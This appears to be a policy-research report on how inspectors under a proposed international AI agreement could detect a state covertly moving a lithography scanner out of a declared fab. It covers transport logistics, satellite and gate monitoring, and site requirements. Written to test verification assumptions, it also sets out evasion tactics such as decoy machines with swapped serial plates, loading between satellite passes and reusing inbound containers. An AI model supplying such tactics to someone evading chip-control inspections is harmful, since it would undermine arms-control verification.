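# Detecting the Covert Relocation of a Lithography Scanner from a Declared Fab

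## Scanners, declared fabs and continuity of knowledge

A lithography scanner prints circuit patterns on silicon wafers, the thin discs from which manufacturers cut computer chips. No chip factory, or fab, can mass-produce advanced processors without scanners, and very few companies can build one. Several researchers have therefore proposed that an international agreement limiting artificial intelligence (AI) should track the machines that make AI chips as well as the chips themselves. Under such an agreement, a state would report every advanced scanner and the fab that houses it, and would open that declared fab to inspectors.

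A state that wanted chips outside the agreement might then try covert relocation, which means moving a declared scanner to an undeclared place without notifying the inspectorate. Its best chance would come during an inspection gap, a period when neither inspectors nor their instruments can confirm that the scanner is in place. Such gaps can arise without any plan to cheat. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that the United States and Russia suspended inspections under New START, their treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, when the Covid-19 pandemic began, and that Russia suspended its participation altogether during its invasion of Ukraine. The harm a similar gap would do to a chip agreement depends largely on how quickly a state can move a scanner and get it working again.

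### What a count of scanners can bound

Before a wafer reaches the scanner, another machine coats it with a light-sensitive film. The scanner uses light to project a reduced image of a mask onto a small rectangle of the wafer while the mask and wafer move in step. The mask is a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip. The scanner repeats this until it has covered the wafer. Other machines then develop the film, etch the pattern into the material beneath and lay down new material, and the wafer returns to a scanner for its next layer. An advanced chip needs dozens of these passes.

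Because every wafer has to return so often, the number of scanners puts a ceiling on the number of finished wafers. Let N be the number of scanners of a given type, r the wafers each can expose in an hour, h the hours each runs in a year, and L the exposures that one finished wafer needs on that type of machine. Yearly output W then obeys

W ≤ N × r × h ÷ L.

As an illustration with round figures, suppose a scanner exposes 150 wafers an hour and runs 7,000 hours a year. If a chip design needs 20 exposures on that scanner, it can support at most 52,500 finished wafers a year. With room for 60 large AI processors on each wafer, that is 3.15 million processors a year before the fab discards the faulty ones.

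*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspectors use a fab's floor area or its number of lithography machines to estimate the maximum number of chips it could produce. An inspector who finds the most advanced type of machine also knows roughly what class of chip the fab can make.

The ceiling holds only if the count is complete, and missing even one scanner is serious. One draft agreement, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would require states to declare any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors. In the example above, one good wafer holds more than that. A hidden scanner can't make chips without etching and deposition equipment and other scanners for the remaining layers. But a state that already had those things in an undeclared building, and lacked only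 the scarcest machine, would gain a great deal by moving one there.

### Three kinds of scanner

Scanners differ mainly in the light they use. A scanner can print finer lines if it has a shorter wavelength or a larger numerical aperture (NA), which measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather. The narrowest line it can print in a dense pattern is roughly k × λ ÷ NA, where λ is the wavelength and k is a factor that skilled engineers can reduce to about 0.3.

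EUV scanners use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. With the standard aperture of 0.33, the formula gives lines about 12 nanometres wide, and chipmakers use these machines for the finest layers of their most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV scanners for chip production. They are larger than other scanners, and the newest type, High-NA, is the largest. It has an aperture of 0.55 and prints lines about 7 nanometres wide.

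EUV scanners are also few in number. ASML, which makes them, circulated a document in Washington in 2026 that listed 314 working and 26 decommissioned machines by location, according to the technology site Silicon Canals. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says the company knows where each one is and how it is running, according to *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. High-NA machines are even rarer. Huang (2026), in *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker*, counted ten in operation at four customers and three more in shipment or installation. An inspectorate could plausibly know every one of these machines by serial number.

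Immersion DUV scanners use deep ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres and keep a film of water between lens and wafer, which raises the aperture to about 1.35. The formula then gives lines of about 43 nanometres. Fabs make finer features by multiple patterning, which builds up one layer from several exposures. This raises L in the inequality above, so each machine yields fewer finished wafers, but advanced chips remain possible. The German site WinFuture reported in *Großeinkauf* (2026) that China has apparently bought up hundreds of these ASML machines, which can make fairly advanced chips but not the very latest.

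The stock of immersion machines is also growing faster than the EUV stock. An analyst quoted in LaPedus's *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* expected sales of about 130 new immersion machines in 2026, the same as the year before, against about 65 standard EUV machines. Immersion sales over those two years come close to the number of EUV machines now working worldwide.

Dry DUV scanners work without the water, at 193 or 248 nanometres, and print the coarser layers. Leading fabs need them because even the most advanced chip has many layers that do not justify a better machine, and older fabs use little else. ASML shares this market with the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon, and no list like the one for EUV covers it. A dry scanner on its own would do little for a state that wanted AI chips. Both kinds of DUV machine are smaller than an EUV scanner. Immersion machines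 are the awkward case for an inspectorate because they are capable enough to matter and much more numerous than EUV scanners.

### What the proposals ask of chip-making machines

Baker gives the fullest list of measures, intended to show that reliable verification could be done with methods nuclear inspectors already know, not to recommend a policy. States would register each cutting-edge AI chip, and each machine that makes such chips, with an international organisation, giving its location, technical specifications and unique identifier, and would keep the register up to date. Inspectors would visit fabs for what Baker calls undeclared item inspections, looking for machines missing from the register. They would also check the building against its declared design for secret rooms. Monitors at the perimeter would watch for undeclared chips going out and undeclared machines or machine parts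 coming in.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, base their proposal on a narrow supply chain, in which they say fewer than 20 facilities fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. They propose registering the key production sites, inspecting fabs and monitoring them continuously. They think tracking critical equipment such as EUV machines would probably make it feasible to prevent covert chip production "for years". This is a strong claim, and it depends on the tracking being continuous.

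The draft agreement already mentioned comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under Article VI, a technical body would monitor chip fabs and key inputs to chip production, and the commentary lists EUV machines among the inputs to monitor first. No party could sell or transfer chip-making equipment without authorisation. Even a transfer within one member state would need the consensus of an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China. Chips would be treated more leniently, with a presumption of approval. Scher and colleagues explain that a chip is useful for a few years, whereas manufacturing capacity can keep producing chips for many years, possibly after its owner has left the agreement.

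These proposals mostly give relocation little direct attention. Wasil and colleagues list one way to defeat a fab inspection, "concealing unauthorized manufacturing capabilities", which would cover a scanner moved to a secret site but does not single it out. Baker does propose that cameras and satellite positioning devices accompany machines in transit, and that inspectors be present when a machine is sent for destruction, in case someone diverts it. But the routes to secret production that Baker examines are false production figures, unlisted machines inside declared fabs, and undeclared fabs. Inspectors would find undeclared fabs through satellite images, sales records and inspections of suspected sites. Baker does not treat moving a listed, working scanner from a declared fab to an undeclared one as a separate route, though the perimeter monitors ought to catch it.

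Scher and colleagues address relocation as a legal question. A covert move would breach a rule that every transfer needs approval, if "transfer" includes a company moving a machine between two of its own buildings. The draft is clear about chips: states must give at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer, domestic or international, and inspectors may watch. Article VI has no matching notice period for scanners, which is odd because they are a much greater concern in the draft.

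### Continuity of knowledge

For decades, nuclear inspectors have had to verify that objects stayed in place between inspections. They try to preserve what they call continuity of knowledge, which is unbroken, verified information that an item is still the one they inspected earlier and that nobody has moved or altered it. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) uses this idea to define containment and surveillance. Containment means structural features of a building, container or piece of equipment that maintain continuity of knowledge by preventing anyone from reaching or moving items undetected. Surveillance means collecting information for the same purpose, through inspectors' observation or recording devices.

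In a hypothetical example, an inspector visits a hall with four scanners on 1 March. The inspector counts them, checks each serial number against the operator's declaration, and seals each scanner's frame to an anchor in the floor with a loop that nobody can open without leaving a trace. A camera covers the only door wide enough for a scanner. On 1 June the inspector returns and counts four scanners again.

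The two counts establish only that four machines were there on two particular days. One of them might have left and returned in between, or a different machine might now carry its number. If the seals are intact, they rule out both possibilities, and the camera record provides independent evidence for the same conclusion. The March check is then still valid in June, so the inspector doesn't have to repeat it in full.

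Now suppose that the camera lost power from 10 to 24 April and that someone broke one of the seals. The June count can establish that four scanners are present, but not what happened during those two weeks. The IAEA uses passive seals, which an inspector has to examine later, and active seals, which log each opening and closing electronically. A broken passive seal is evidence that someone opened it at some time since March. An active seal would also give the date, and therefore the length of the gap.

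Two cautions from nuclear practice apply to scanners. When a seal or camera record shows an anomaly, the IAEA verifies the material itself, because the anomaly does not prove that any is missing. The IAEA also treats the seal, the enclosure and the means of attachment as one sealing system, and inspectors must examine all three. A scanner's enclosure is hard to seal because service engineers routinely open the machine and would break any seal on its panels. Seals on floor anchors and exits would probably last longer.

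Scanners are easier to watch than much nuclear material because they can be counted, which avoids the measurement error that comes with powders and liquids, and because there are few EUV scanners. In 2021, IAEA inspectors verified about 27,900 seals on nuclear material or critical equipment. Putting one seal on each of the world's working EUV scanners would add roughly one per cent to that total.

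### Absent, in transit, or running elsewhere

An inspectorate guarding against relocation may be trying to detect that a scanner is missing from its declared location, in transit, or running somewhere else. All three can be called "detection", so they are easy to confuse, and an argument about inspection gaps that confuses them will be flawed.

Absence is the easiest of these to establish, because an inspector only has to visit the bay and find it empty, however the scanner left. But the inspector may have no idea where it went. If the crates left among ordinary deliveries under a cloudy sky, nobody saw them, and if the scanner is still in pieces in a warehouse, there is no operation to detect.

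A scanner's removal can be detected in transit even when a count of machines misses it. Suppose a driver reports outsized crates leaving a fab at night. Inspectors arrive the next morning and count the right number of scanners, because the operator has put a retired machine in the empty bay and fitted it with the missing scanner's serial plate. The crates, which held the missing scanner, have gone into storage, and no covert production has begun. Baker's cameras and positioning devices would not have helped, because they accompany only shipments that the operator has declared.

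Evidence of operation comes last, since a scanner has to be installed before it can run, but it can accumulate for years. Wasil and colleagues suggest using satellite images and heat signatures to find unauthorised chip manufacturing, and rewarding insiders who report it. An engineer might reveal a scanner running in an undeclared building even though nobody saw it being moved and the decoy still passes every count at the declared fab. Inspectors would then know that the state had broken the agreement, but not yet whether they had found a relocated machine or one that had never been on the register.

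These findings also leave different amounts of time for a response. Detection is timely here if it comes early enough for others to act before the violator benefits. If an inspector finds the bay empty the day after removal, nearly all of the relocation is still to come. By the time someone proves that the scanner is producing wafers elsewhere, the violator may already have chips.

### The argument about inspection gaps

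The case for tolerating a short gap depends on the minimum relocation time, which is the shortest credible time a determined government would need to go from switching a scanner off at the old site to getting useful output at the new one. Scher and Thiergart assume opponents who might spend billions of dollars on evading verification, and they warn against inferring what states could do from what companies do today to save money. The argument has four premises.

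1. Removal and transport are conspicuous. Nobody can dismantle a scanner, take it out of a declared fab and carry it away without signs that outsiders could notice.
2. The new site is demanding. A scanner works only in a specially built place, which takes a long time to prepare and is hard to hide.
3. Requalification is slow. Engineers need months of tests and adjustments to bring a reinstalled scanner back to the accuracy that production requires.
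4. The vendor is indispensable. A state cannot move a scanner and restart it without the maker's people, parts and software, and the maker would refuse or raise the alarm.

Conspicuous transport helps only if someone is watching when the scanner is moved, whereas slow requalification delays a violator regardless. A site that a state finished building before the gap began adds no delay, however hard it was to build. All four premises look stronger for an EUV scanner than for a DUV machine, which is smaller and may come from a different maker.

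If the premises hold, the minimum relocation time is much longer than a short inspection gap. Inspectors who return after a few weeks and find the scanner in place can therefore be confident that it produced nothing useful elsewhere in the meantime. If it is missing, they still have time to act before it makes chips.

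## Dismantling, crating and transport

The first premise, that removal and transport are conspicuous, holds better at some stages than at others, because some take place deep inside a building and others on a public road.

### Taking a scanner out of a working fab

Compound Semiconductor's *Productively Managing Equipment Relocations* (2016) describes how specialist movers remove chip-making machines in general. The article comes from NSTAR, which sells this service and has an incentive to stress its difficulty, but the order of the steps is uncontroversial.

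Technicians first "fingerprint" the machine by recording its current performance, keeping the results of its last qualification and copying its software, so that the people who rebuild it know what state to restore it to. This would look much like maintenance to a colleague in the next bay.

The crew then shuts the machine down, flushes out gases and liquids, and cleans off anything hazardous. Some jobs need protective suits and breathing apparatus. An EUV scanner makes its light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin in a near-vacuum, with a little hydrogen to keep the mirrors clean, so the crew has to clear the hydrogen and deal with the tin. DUV scanners have lasers that contain fluorine, and on an immersion machine the crew also has to drain the water.

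Next, the crew has to disconnect the scanner and cap or plug every line. The EUV scanner that Intel installed at Leixlip in Ireland has about 700 connections for electricity, gases, chemicals and mechanical services, according to an account on the website of Engineers Ireland, a professional body. A larger crew can work faster. If two technicians can disconnect and cap ten lines in a shift, ten such pairs would finish in seven shifts.

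The crew can now partly dismantle the machine. The Leixlip scanner contains 100,000 parts and 40,000 bolts, and movers leave most of them in place. They separate the machine into modules as large as they can carry, because every joint they open means more assembly and adjustment later. In VRR's *Creating the mother of all unit load devices*, a maker of air cargo containers recalls a customer who wanted the modules to be as big as possible for this reason.

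The Leixlip fab has cranes built in above the cleanroom, which lower the modules onto the scanner's pedestal. A fab with cranes like these can also use them to lift the modules off, so the heaviest lifting happens indoors, out of satellite view. The crew labels and wraps the loose parts, packs them with an inventory, crates the large modules and takes everything to a loading dock. The wrapping has to be clean because dust on a mirror could do lasting damage.

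If the fab is still making chips, the crew has to do all this without disturbing the machines nearby. Compound Semiconductor describes a job in which movers took more than 70 machines from Israel to Singapore while chip production continued around them. The same engineers worked at both ends, and the team prepared the Singapore site during the removal in Israel. A government relocating a scanner covertly could do the same.

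The time and crew needed to remove a scanner are much less clear, and NSTAR's article gives no figures for either. More than 100 ASML staff supported the rebuilding at Leixlip, along with Intel's engineers and trade contractors, so a removal crew of several dozen is a reasonable guess. A reasonable guess for the duration is a few weeks, or less if a government will work round the clock and risk some damage.

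During the journey, the crew has to keep shock, tilt, temperature and humidity within limits. MOL Logistics' *Safe and On-Time Delivery of High-Precision Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* describes low-bed trucks with air suspension, climate control throughout, and shock watches, small devices that show whether a crate has been knocked. Movers often add similar indicators for tilt. VRR built three containers for one of ASML's newest machines, one of which heats and cools the other two. According to VRR (2022), the containers hold a constant temperature in outside air from −25°C to 45°C and fit on both trucks and aircraft. A careless mover could ignore these limits, but the damage would show up later, when engineers tried to restore the machine's original accuracy.

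### The move from Oregon to Leixlip

The best-documented move of an installed EUV scanner between fabs is Intel's. The company took apart a machine at its development site in Oregon, flew it to Leixlip, Ireland, and rebuilt it there, in a building that had taken 18 months to prepare. Engineers Ireland reports that the move used four Boeing 747 freighters, and more than 35 trucks for the last leg by road, with pieces weighing up to 15 tonnes. The scanner reached Leixlip in March 2022. Club386's *First EUV machine arrives at Intel's Fab 34 plant in Ireland* reports that Intel had been shipping it in parts since December.

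Thirty-five truckloads over three months average fewer than three a week. Each aircraft would have brought about nine truckloads, so someone watching the Leixlip gate would probably have seen a few batches of trucks, weeks apart, rather than one large convoy.

Outsiders did follow the move. In *Intel moves EUV litho track and scanner from Oregon to Ireland*, a thread on the industry forum SemiWiki, Chen noted that Intel had sent the scanner some months after the machine that coats and develops its wafers. The thread quotes Intel as saying that it ships tools among its fabs worldwide and that the transfer of older tools from Oregon is "a completely normal part of our process". Although the contributors follow the industry closely and Intel was willing to talk about the move, they couldn't agree on whether that statement covered the EUV scanner.

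The Leixlip case shows that a team can take an installed EUV scanner apart, fly it to another continent and rebuild it. It is weak evidence on how visible a secret move would be, because Intel publicised it and ASML sent people to help. Other well-known shipments were also publicised, so they have the same limitation. When ASML sent Intel the first High-NA machine in December 2023, it posted a photograph of one crated segment with a red ribbon round it, according to The Star's *ASML ships first "High NA" lithography system to Intel* (2023). A year later the chipmaker Rapidus received Japan's first EUV scanner, and TrendForce's *Japan's Rapidus to Receive First EUV in mid-December* (2024) named the airport a month ahead.

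### Crates, containers and tonnes

Four aircraft and 35 trucks is more than ASML usually quotes. In DHL's *Focus on the details* (April 2018), Yolanda van Norden, an ASML logistics director, gives 20 trucks and three Boeing freighters for the company's largest machines. Raaijmakers, in *Doing nothing is not an option*, also gives three 747s for each EUV system, and popular accounts often add about 40 freight containers. Intel also reports 20 trucks for the first High-NA machine, which is larger, carrying more than 250 crates inside 43 freight containers. *The Star* reports 250 crates, "including 13 large containers".

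The figures differ partly because they use different units. Crates go inside containers and a truck can carry more than one container, so 250 crates, 43 containers and 20 trucks can all describe the same shipment. The 13 large containers probably hold the biggest modules. A High-NA machine's 43 containers are close to the usual 40 for a standard machine, although the containers may not be the same size.

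Leixlip's higher count is harder to explain. Intel sent the machine in instalments, which tends to leave trucks and aircraft partly empty, and a used machine may travel with pumps and other equipment that the maker would normally ship separately. New machines don't always need exactly three aircraft. DHL (2025) describes four charter flights of chip-making equipment from Amsterdam to New Chitose, the airport where Rapidus's scanner landed. DHL doesn't name the machine, but the date and route are consistent with the Rapidus delivery.

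The stated weights also need care because they use different units. Intel puts each High-NA system at more than 150 metric tons, a caption on the same page describes a "165-ton" tool, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel shares biggest unboxing video ever* gives about 330,000 pounds. These figures agree, since 165 US tons and 330,000 pounds are both about 150 metric tons.

ASML puts the weight at about 180 tonnes. DutchNews' *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (2026) applies this figure to EUV machines in general, whereas IO+'s *ASML denies selling advanced chip machine to China* applies it to the company's most advanced EUV systems, which would mean High-NA. If the figure is for High-NA systems, it may not conflict with Intel's "more than 150" tonnes. ASML may also be counting supporting equipment that Intel leaves out.

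The reported size and weight of a scanner depend on what is counted as part of the machine. SemiMedia (2024) gives Rapidus's scanner as 71 tons and 3.4 metres tall. The Leixlip machine spans four levels of the factory, from the basement to a crane in the ceiling, so that height can only describe the part that stands in the cleanroom. The weight probably describes only that part too. A fair working range for a whole EUV system is 150 to 180 tonnes.

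At that weight, 20 trucks carry only eight or nine tonnes each, although an ordinary articulated truck can carry more than 20 tonnes. The scanner needs so many trucks because its modules are bulky and fragile. A government in a hurry might manage with fewer than a careful manufacturer would use, but it couldn't shrink the biggest modules, which may be getting bigger. VRR designed its largest container for ASML to carry the weight of three London double-decker buses, about twice the weight of the heaviest piece that went to Leixlip.

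### How much smaller the DUV machines are

The chipmaker Infineon has offered two dry DUV scanners for sale from Dresden, both made by ASML in 2003. *ASML-AT1250 DUV193nm* lists one at 18,850 kilograms and 3.1 metres high. *Exposure Tool ASML 8" AT1200B* lists the other at 8,350 kilograms, with a footprint of 2.1 by 4.6 metres and a height of 2.2 metres. Machines this similar should not differ so much in weight. The most likely reason is again that the listings include different equipment, as the lighter machine's listing treats its laser as an accessory.

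Either machine would fit on one to three trucks. Infineon makes the buyer responsible for disconnection, packing, crating and delivery, which suggests that buyers can hire someone to do this work.

Comparable figures are hard to find for immersion scanners, the DUV machines that matter most. They belong to the same ASML TWINSCAN family as the dry AT1250, but add water handling and more elaborate optics. A sensible rough estimate is a few tens of tonnes and a handful of truckloads. Used immersion scanners are also sold openly, as in Moov's resale listing *ASML TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di*.

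| Type of scanner | Stated weight | Shipping volume | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry DUV (AT1200B) | 8.4 tonnes, perhaps without its laser | One to three trucks (estimate) | Infineon |
| Dry DUV (AT1250) | 18.9 tonnes | One to three trucks (estimate) | Infineon |
| Immersion DUV | A few tens of tonnes (estimate) | A handful of trucks (estimate) | None |
| Standard EUV, new | 71 tons, probably the cleanroom part only; about 180 tonnes for EUV machines in general | Three aircraft, 20 trucks, about 40 containers | SemiMedia; DutchNews; DHL |
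| Standard EUV, Oregon to Leixlip | Pieces of up to 15 tonnes | Four aircraft, more than 35 trucks | Engineers Ireland |
| High-NA EUV | More than 150 tonnes | Several aircraft, 20 trucks, more than 250 crates in 43 containers | Intel |

### Who could notice

The fab's own staff would be the first to know that a scanner was gone. The removal crew would know, and so would the operators of neighbouring machines and the planners who have to route wafers around the missing scanner, even if a retired machine in the empty bay might fool a visiting inspector. At least a hundred people might know within a week. Whether any of them would tell an inspectorate depends on what the state does to people who talk and whether the inspectorate has given them a safe way to report.

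Monitors at the gate have the easiest technical task. VRR's *RZX Container*, built for lithography machines, has a footprint of about 3.2 by 5 metres, and the largest container VRR has made for ASML is more than seven metres long and three wide. Ordinary trucks in Europe and the United States are about 2.6 metres wide. Requiring monitors to open any outgoing load wider than that would probably reveal the main modules of an EUV scanner, even if smaller crates went undetected. Baker's perimeter monitors would look for chips going out and machines coming in, so they would also need instructions to check for machines going out.

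A weakness of gate monitors is that an inspection gap may remove them too. If a state expels the inspectors and cuts power to their cameras, the only monitoring left is whatever the state doesn't control or hasn't thought about.

Customs officers can open crates, and MOL Logistics notes that oversized cargo can go through customs while still on the truck. But the exporting country's officers work for the cheating government. If the scanner leaves the country, it must also pass customs in a second country, so the cheating government needs either a willing partner there or papers good enough to deceive the officers.

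Flight-tracking data is more independent. Most large aircraft broadcast their positions, and hobbyists publish the tracks, so four charters from Amsterdam to Hokkaido would be easy to find afterwards. The job also involved many people on the ground. DHL planned it for a year with the airline and its customers, and the partners brought in a special loader from Narita Airport to load and unload the aircraft. But a track does not show what an aircraft is carrying, and military transports can fly without broadcasting. Public accounts can also conflict, even for a famous shipment. Intel reported that the first High-NA machine landed in Seattle, while Tom's Hardware reported that it landed in Portland.

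A state could also move the scanner by ship instead of by air. APM Terminals (2024), a port operator, describes a June 2024 trial in which ASML sent a reticle stage, the part that holds the mask, by sea. ASML says a growing number of its shipments to customers now go by sea. A ship is slower, but the scanner's crates would be among thousands of other boxes. The trial covered only one module, so it doesn't show that a whole EUV scanner could safely make the trip.

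### Truckloads, traffic and satellite passes

Commercial satellites can photograph a fab every day in enough detail to count trucks. Whether the images would reveal a scanner's removal depends on the fab's normal traffic. Large fabs receive gases, chemicals, wafers and spare parts all day, and many also have builders on site. Suppose that roughly 150 trucks visit on an average day and that a scanner leaves in 20 to 35 truckloads.

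| Removal spread over | Extra trucks a day | Increase over normal traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 20 to 35 | 13 to 23% |
| 5 days | 4 to 7 | 3 to 5% |
| 30 days | About 1 | Less than 1% |

If daily traffic varies at random around 150 trucks, an ordinary day will often be a dozen above or below the average. An extra 35 trucks in one day would stand out, and an extra 20 might. Spread over five days, the removal would add only four to seven trucks a day, too few to distinguish from ordinary variation. The operator could hide even the one-day surge by postponing other deliveries. At a small fab with 30 trucks a day, the five-day removal would be about as noticeable as the one-day removal at a fab with 150.

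A satellite might instead image an individual load. Suppose it can image through cloud and darkness and passes once a day, at an hour the operator doesn't know. If a truck stands in the open for an hour during loading, the satellite has a 1 in 24 chance of imaging it. If each load leaves on a different day, the chance of imaging at least one is 57 per cent for 20 loads and 77 per cent for 35.

If the crew loads two trucks at a time without a break, 20 loads take ten hours, and the chance that the satellite passes during that time is 42 per cent. For 35 loads, the chance is 73 per cent. Spreading the loads makes the move harder to detect by counting trucks but gives the satellite slightly more chances to observe it.

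These figures overstate how useful satellites are. Many satellites have published orbits, so an operator can look up the next pass and close the dock door. Ordinary cameras show nothing at night and little through cloud, and a roof over the loading dock hides the loading from every satellite. Trucks stop at the dock 150 times a day, so a picture of one doesn't stand out unless its load is uncovered or unusually wide. More frequent passes would make it harder for the operator to load between them, but wouldn't show what happens under a roof. Satellite pictures are more useful for checking a tip, when an analyst already knows which night and which gate to look at.

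### A move within one country

Aircraft, ships and foreign customs officers matter only if the scanner is going abroad. A state that already has scanners in its declared fabs could drive one to another building on its own territory. The state issues its own permits for wide loads, its police can close a road at night, and it can choose a route with few witnesses. If the second building is on the same site as the first, the crates don't need to travel on a public road.

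Suitable transport wouldn't attract much attention either, because temperature-controlled containers are now ordinary freight equipment, at least for the smaller modules. Nippon Express (2022) announced that its Shanghai company had bought six for chip-making equipment and similar cargo. Lewis (2026), in *Specialised transport for the semiconductor industry*, reports that Qatar Airways Cargo has added similar VRR containers to its fleet.

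A state could also hide a relocated scanner among many lawful shipments. ASML shipped about 130 immersion scanners and 48 EUV scanners in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. ASML (2026) reports selling 153 new lithography systems and 17 used ones in the first half of 2026, or nearly one a day. Although these machines mostly travel into fabs, their reusable containers have to come out again, which could disguise an outgoing scanner. A state could wait for a declared fab to receive a new scanner, then load an old one into the containers that were supposed to leave empty, and a guard who checked only the paperwork would see nothing wrong.

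ASML argues that someone could hardly move a bus-sized machine of about 180 tonnes unnoticed. It was responding to an American suggestion that an EUV scanner had reached China, where ASML says it has never sent one. But that scanner would have had to cross a border. Size and weight are much less of an obstacle to a government moving a scanner between two of its own cities, and ASML's argument then depends on its other point, that the machine needs constant servicing.

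Moving the scanner discreetly takes longer. If a state sends one truckload a day for a month, the bay at the declared fab stands empty or half-empty throughout that month, and an inspector who returns on the tenth day will see it. Engineers can start rebuilding with the first modules, but they can't finish until the last one arrives. Spreading out the loads therefore makes sense for a state that expects a long gap between inspections or has a convincing decoy. A state with only two weeks would have to dismantle the scanner as fast as possible and send the trucks close together, when they are easiest to notice.

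Even a well-planned domestic move of an EUV scanner would leave some evidence. Dozens of people would have taken part, several modules would have been too wide for a normal truck, and the bay would be empty or hold the wrong machine. This evidence would not guarantee detection while the crates are on the road. For that, an inspectorate would need a working gate monitor or an informant, and an informant may take months to come forward.

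The first premise is much weaker for DUV machines. A crew could haul away a dry scanner in a night on one or two trucks, and an immersion scanner probably needs only a few more. Even the EUV scanner's journey within one country takes only a day or two if the state sends all the trucks together. Dismantling the machine causes almost all the delay in this part of a covert relocation, and it is also the step with the least published evidence on how fast a determined crew could work.

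## What the new site needs

A scanner moved from its declared fab can't print anything until it is in a suitable building. According to the second premise, such a building takes a long time to prepare and is hard to hide.

### A floor that barely moves

Ungar and Gordon, two vibration engineers, compare the optical equipment in a fab to a microscope, with an optical column, a stage that holds the image, and a support that keeps the two in position relative to each other. If the whole machine moves with the floor, the image stays where it should be. But no machine is perfectly rigid, so at some frequencies the column and the stage sway by different amounts and the image slides across the wafer.

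A scanner exposes each point of the wafer for roughly a hundredth of a second. Vibration fast enough to go back and forth in that time smears the printed lines, while slower vibration shifts the whole pattern out of alignment with the layer beneath. Manufacturers need layers to line up within a few nanometres, according to *Practical Fractional-Order Variable-Gain Super-Twisting Control with Application to Wafer Stages* (2021), which lists external vibration among the disturbances that a scanner's control system has to overcome. Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) write in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* that even passing traffic can push an EUV scanner out of tolerance.

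Engineers specify floors with generic vibration criteria, called VC curves. Each curve limits the floor's average velocity in every narrow band of frequencies. Brownjohn's *Vibration control of sensitive manufacturing facilities* gives limits from 50 micrometres a second for VC-A, the most lenient level, to 3.125 for VC-E, the strictest of the five, with each limit half the one before. Dividing the velocity by 2πf, where f is the number of vibrations a second, gives the distance the floor moves.

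| Level | Velocity limit (micrometres a second) | Floor movement at 10 vibrations a second | Finest detail the level suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC-A | 50 | 800 nanometres | 8 micrometres |
| VC-B | 25 | 400 nanometres | 3 micrometres |
| VC-C | 12.5 | 200 nanometres | 1 micrometre |
| VC-D | 6.25 | 100 nanometres | 0.3 micrometres |
| VC-E | 3.1 | 50 nanometres | 0.1 micrometres |

The last column follows Newport's *Environmental Vibration Criteria*, which describes VC-E as difficult to achieve in most instances. Fab designers usually aim for VC-D or VC-E where scanners will stand. Even a VC-E floor can move about ten times as far as the pattern can safely shift, so the scanner's own isolators and controls have to remove the excess. The levels are only guidance. The toolmaker's installation specification is binding, according to Daeil Systems' *Vibration isolation for semiconductor metrology*,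 and a state that already runs the scanner will have a copy.

Fabs use a lot of concrete to meet these limits. Brownjohn describes a proposed fab floor on columns a metre square and eight or nine metres apart, and says such floors typically have ribs more than a metre deep. The columns and ribs stiffen the floor, which raises its natural frequency, at which it vibrates most readily, to about 20 vibrations a second. That is above the frequencies at which trucks shake the ground, which reach about 14. The concrete also makes the floor heavier, so it moves less under each footstep.

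Even on that floor, a simulation of one 65-kilogram man walking slowly gave a vibration of about 8 micrometres a second, which meets VC-C but not VC-D. Two simpler methods predicted about 12 and 17. Predictions of how vibration will travel from a road into an unbuilt building are even less reliable, so Brownjohn recommends measuring it once the building is finished.

Cleanroom staff walk on a raised floor with pipes and cables beneath it. These floors resist vibration poorly, according to Tata Consulting Engineers' *Why Vibration Isolation Matters in Semiconductor Fabs and OSAT Facilities*, so sensitive machines may need pedestals anchored to the structural slab below. If the pedestal passes through the raised floor without touching it, vibration from footsteps doesn't reach the scanner directly.

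Tata Consulting Engineers also notes that a slab resting on the ground generally performs better than an elevated one. A state that needed room for only one scanner could therefore choose a low-vibration site far from railways and pour a thick slab there. The work would take competent engineers and some months but no rare materials, and a roof would hide it. The floor requirements for an immersion DUV scanner aren't much less strict, because multiple patterning requires successive exposures to line up almost as precisely as on an EUV scanner.

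### Air, height, power and hydrogen

Cleanrooms for lithography are typically ISO class 5 or better, which means no more than 3,520 particles of half a micrometre or larger per cubic metre of air. Ordinary room air can hold about ten thousand times as many. The fans and filters that clean the air in these rooms are also standard equipment in pharmaceutical plants and older fabs.

An EUV scanner needs more height than other machines, because its modules hang from overhead cranes during assembly and its pumps and laser sit on the floors below. According to eeNews Europe's *Power is next challenge for EUV lithography*, EUV machines tend to go into new buildings for this reason.

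EUV scanners also use far more electricity than DUV machines, partly because a powerful carbon dioxide laser drives the light source. ASML's *Reporting on sustainable long-term value creation* gives 5.5 kilowatt-hours for each pass of a wafer through its NXE:3800E, a standard EUV model. At 200 passes an hour, that is 1.1 megawatts. eeNews Europe puts High-NA machines at up to 1.4 megawatts. An immersion DUV scanner has neither this laser nor a large vacuum system, so it probably uses between a tenth and a fifth as much power as a standard EUV machine. A megawatt is a normal load for a factory and wouldn't draw attention by itself.

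Nearly all of this power ends up as heat, most of which leaves in cooling water. The required flow is the power divided by the product of water's heat capacity and its temperature rise. If the water warms by 10°C, 1.1 megawatts needs about 26 litres a second. The water circulates in a closed loop, so the site doesn't have to be near a river, but it needs chillers, which are often visible on a roof.

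Hydrogen is the most distinctive requirement. According to *Hydrogen Recovery in EUV Lithography* (Bailey, 2023), an EUV scanner uses about 600 standard litres of hydrogen a minute, which is a little under 80 kilograms a day. A large gas trailer carries a few hundred kilograms, so one scanner would need a delivery every four or five days.

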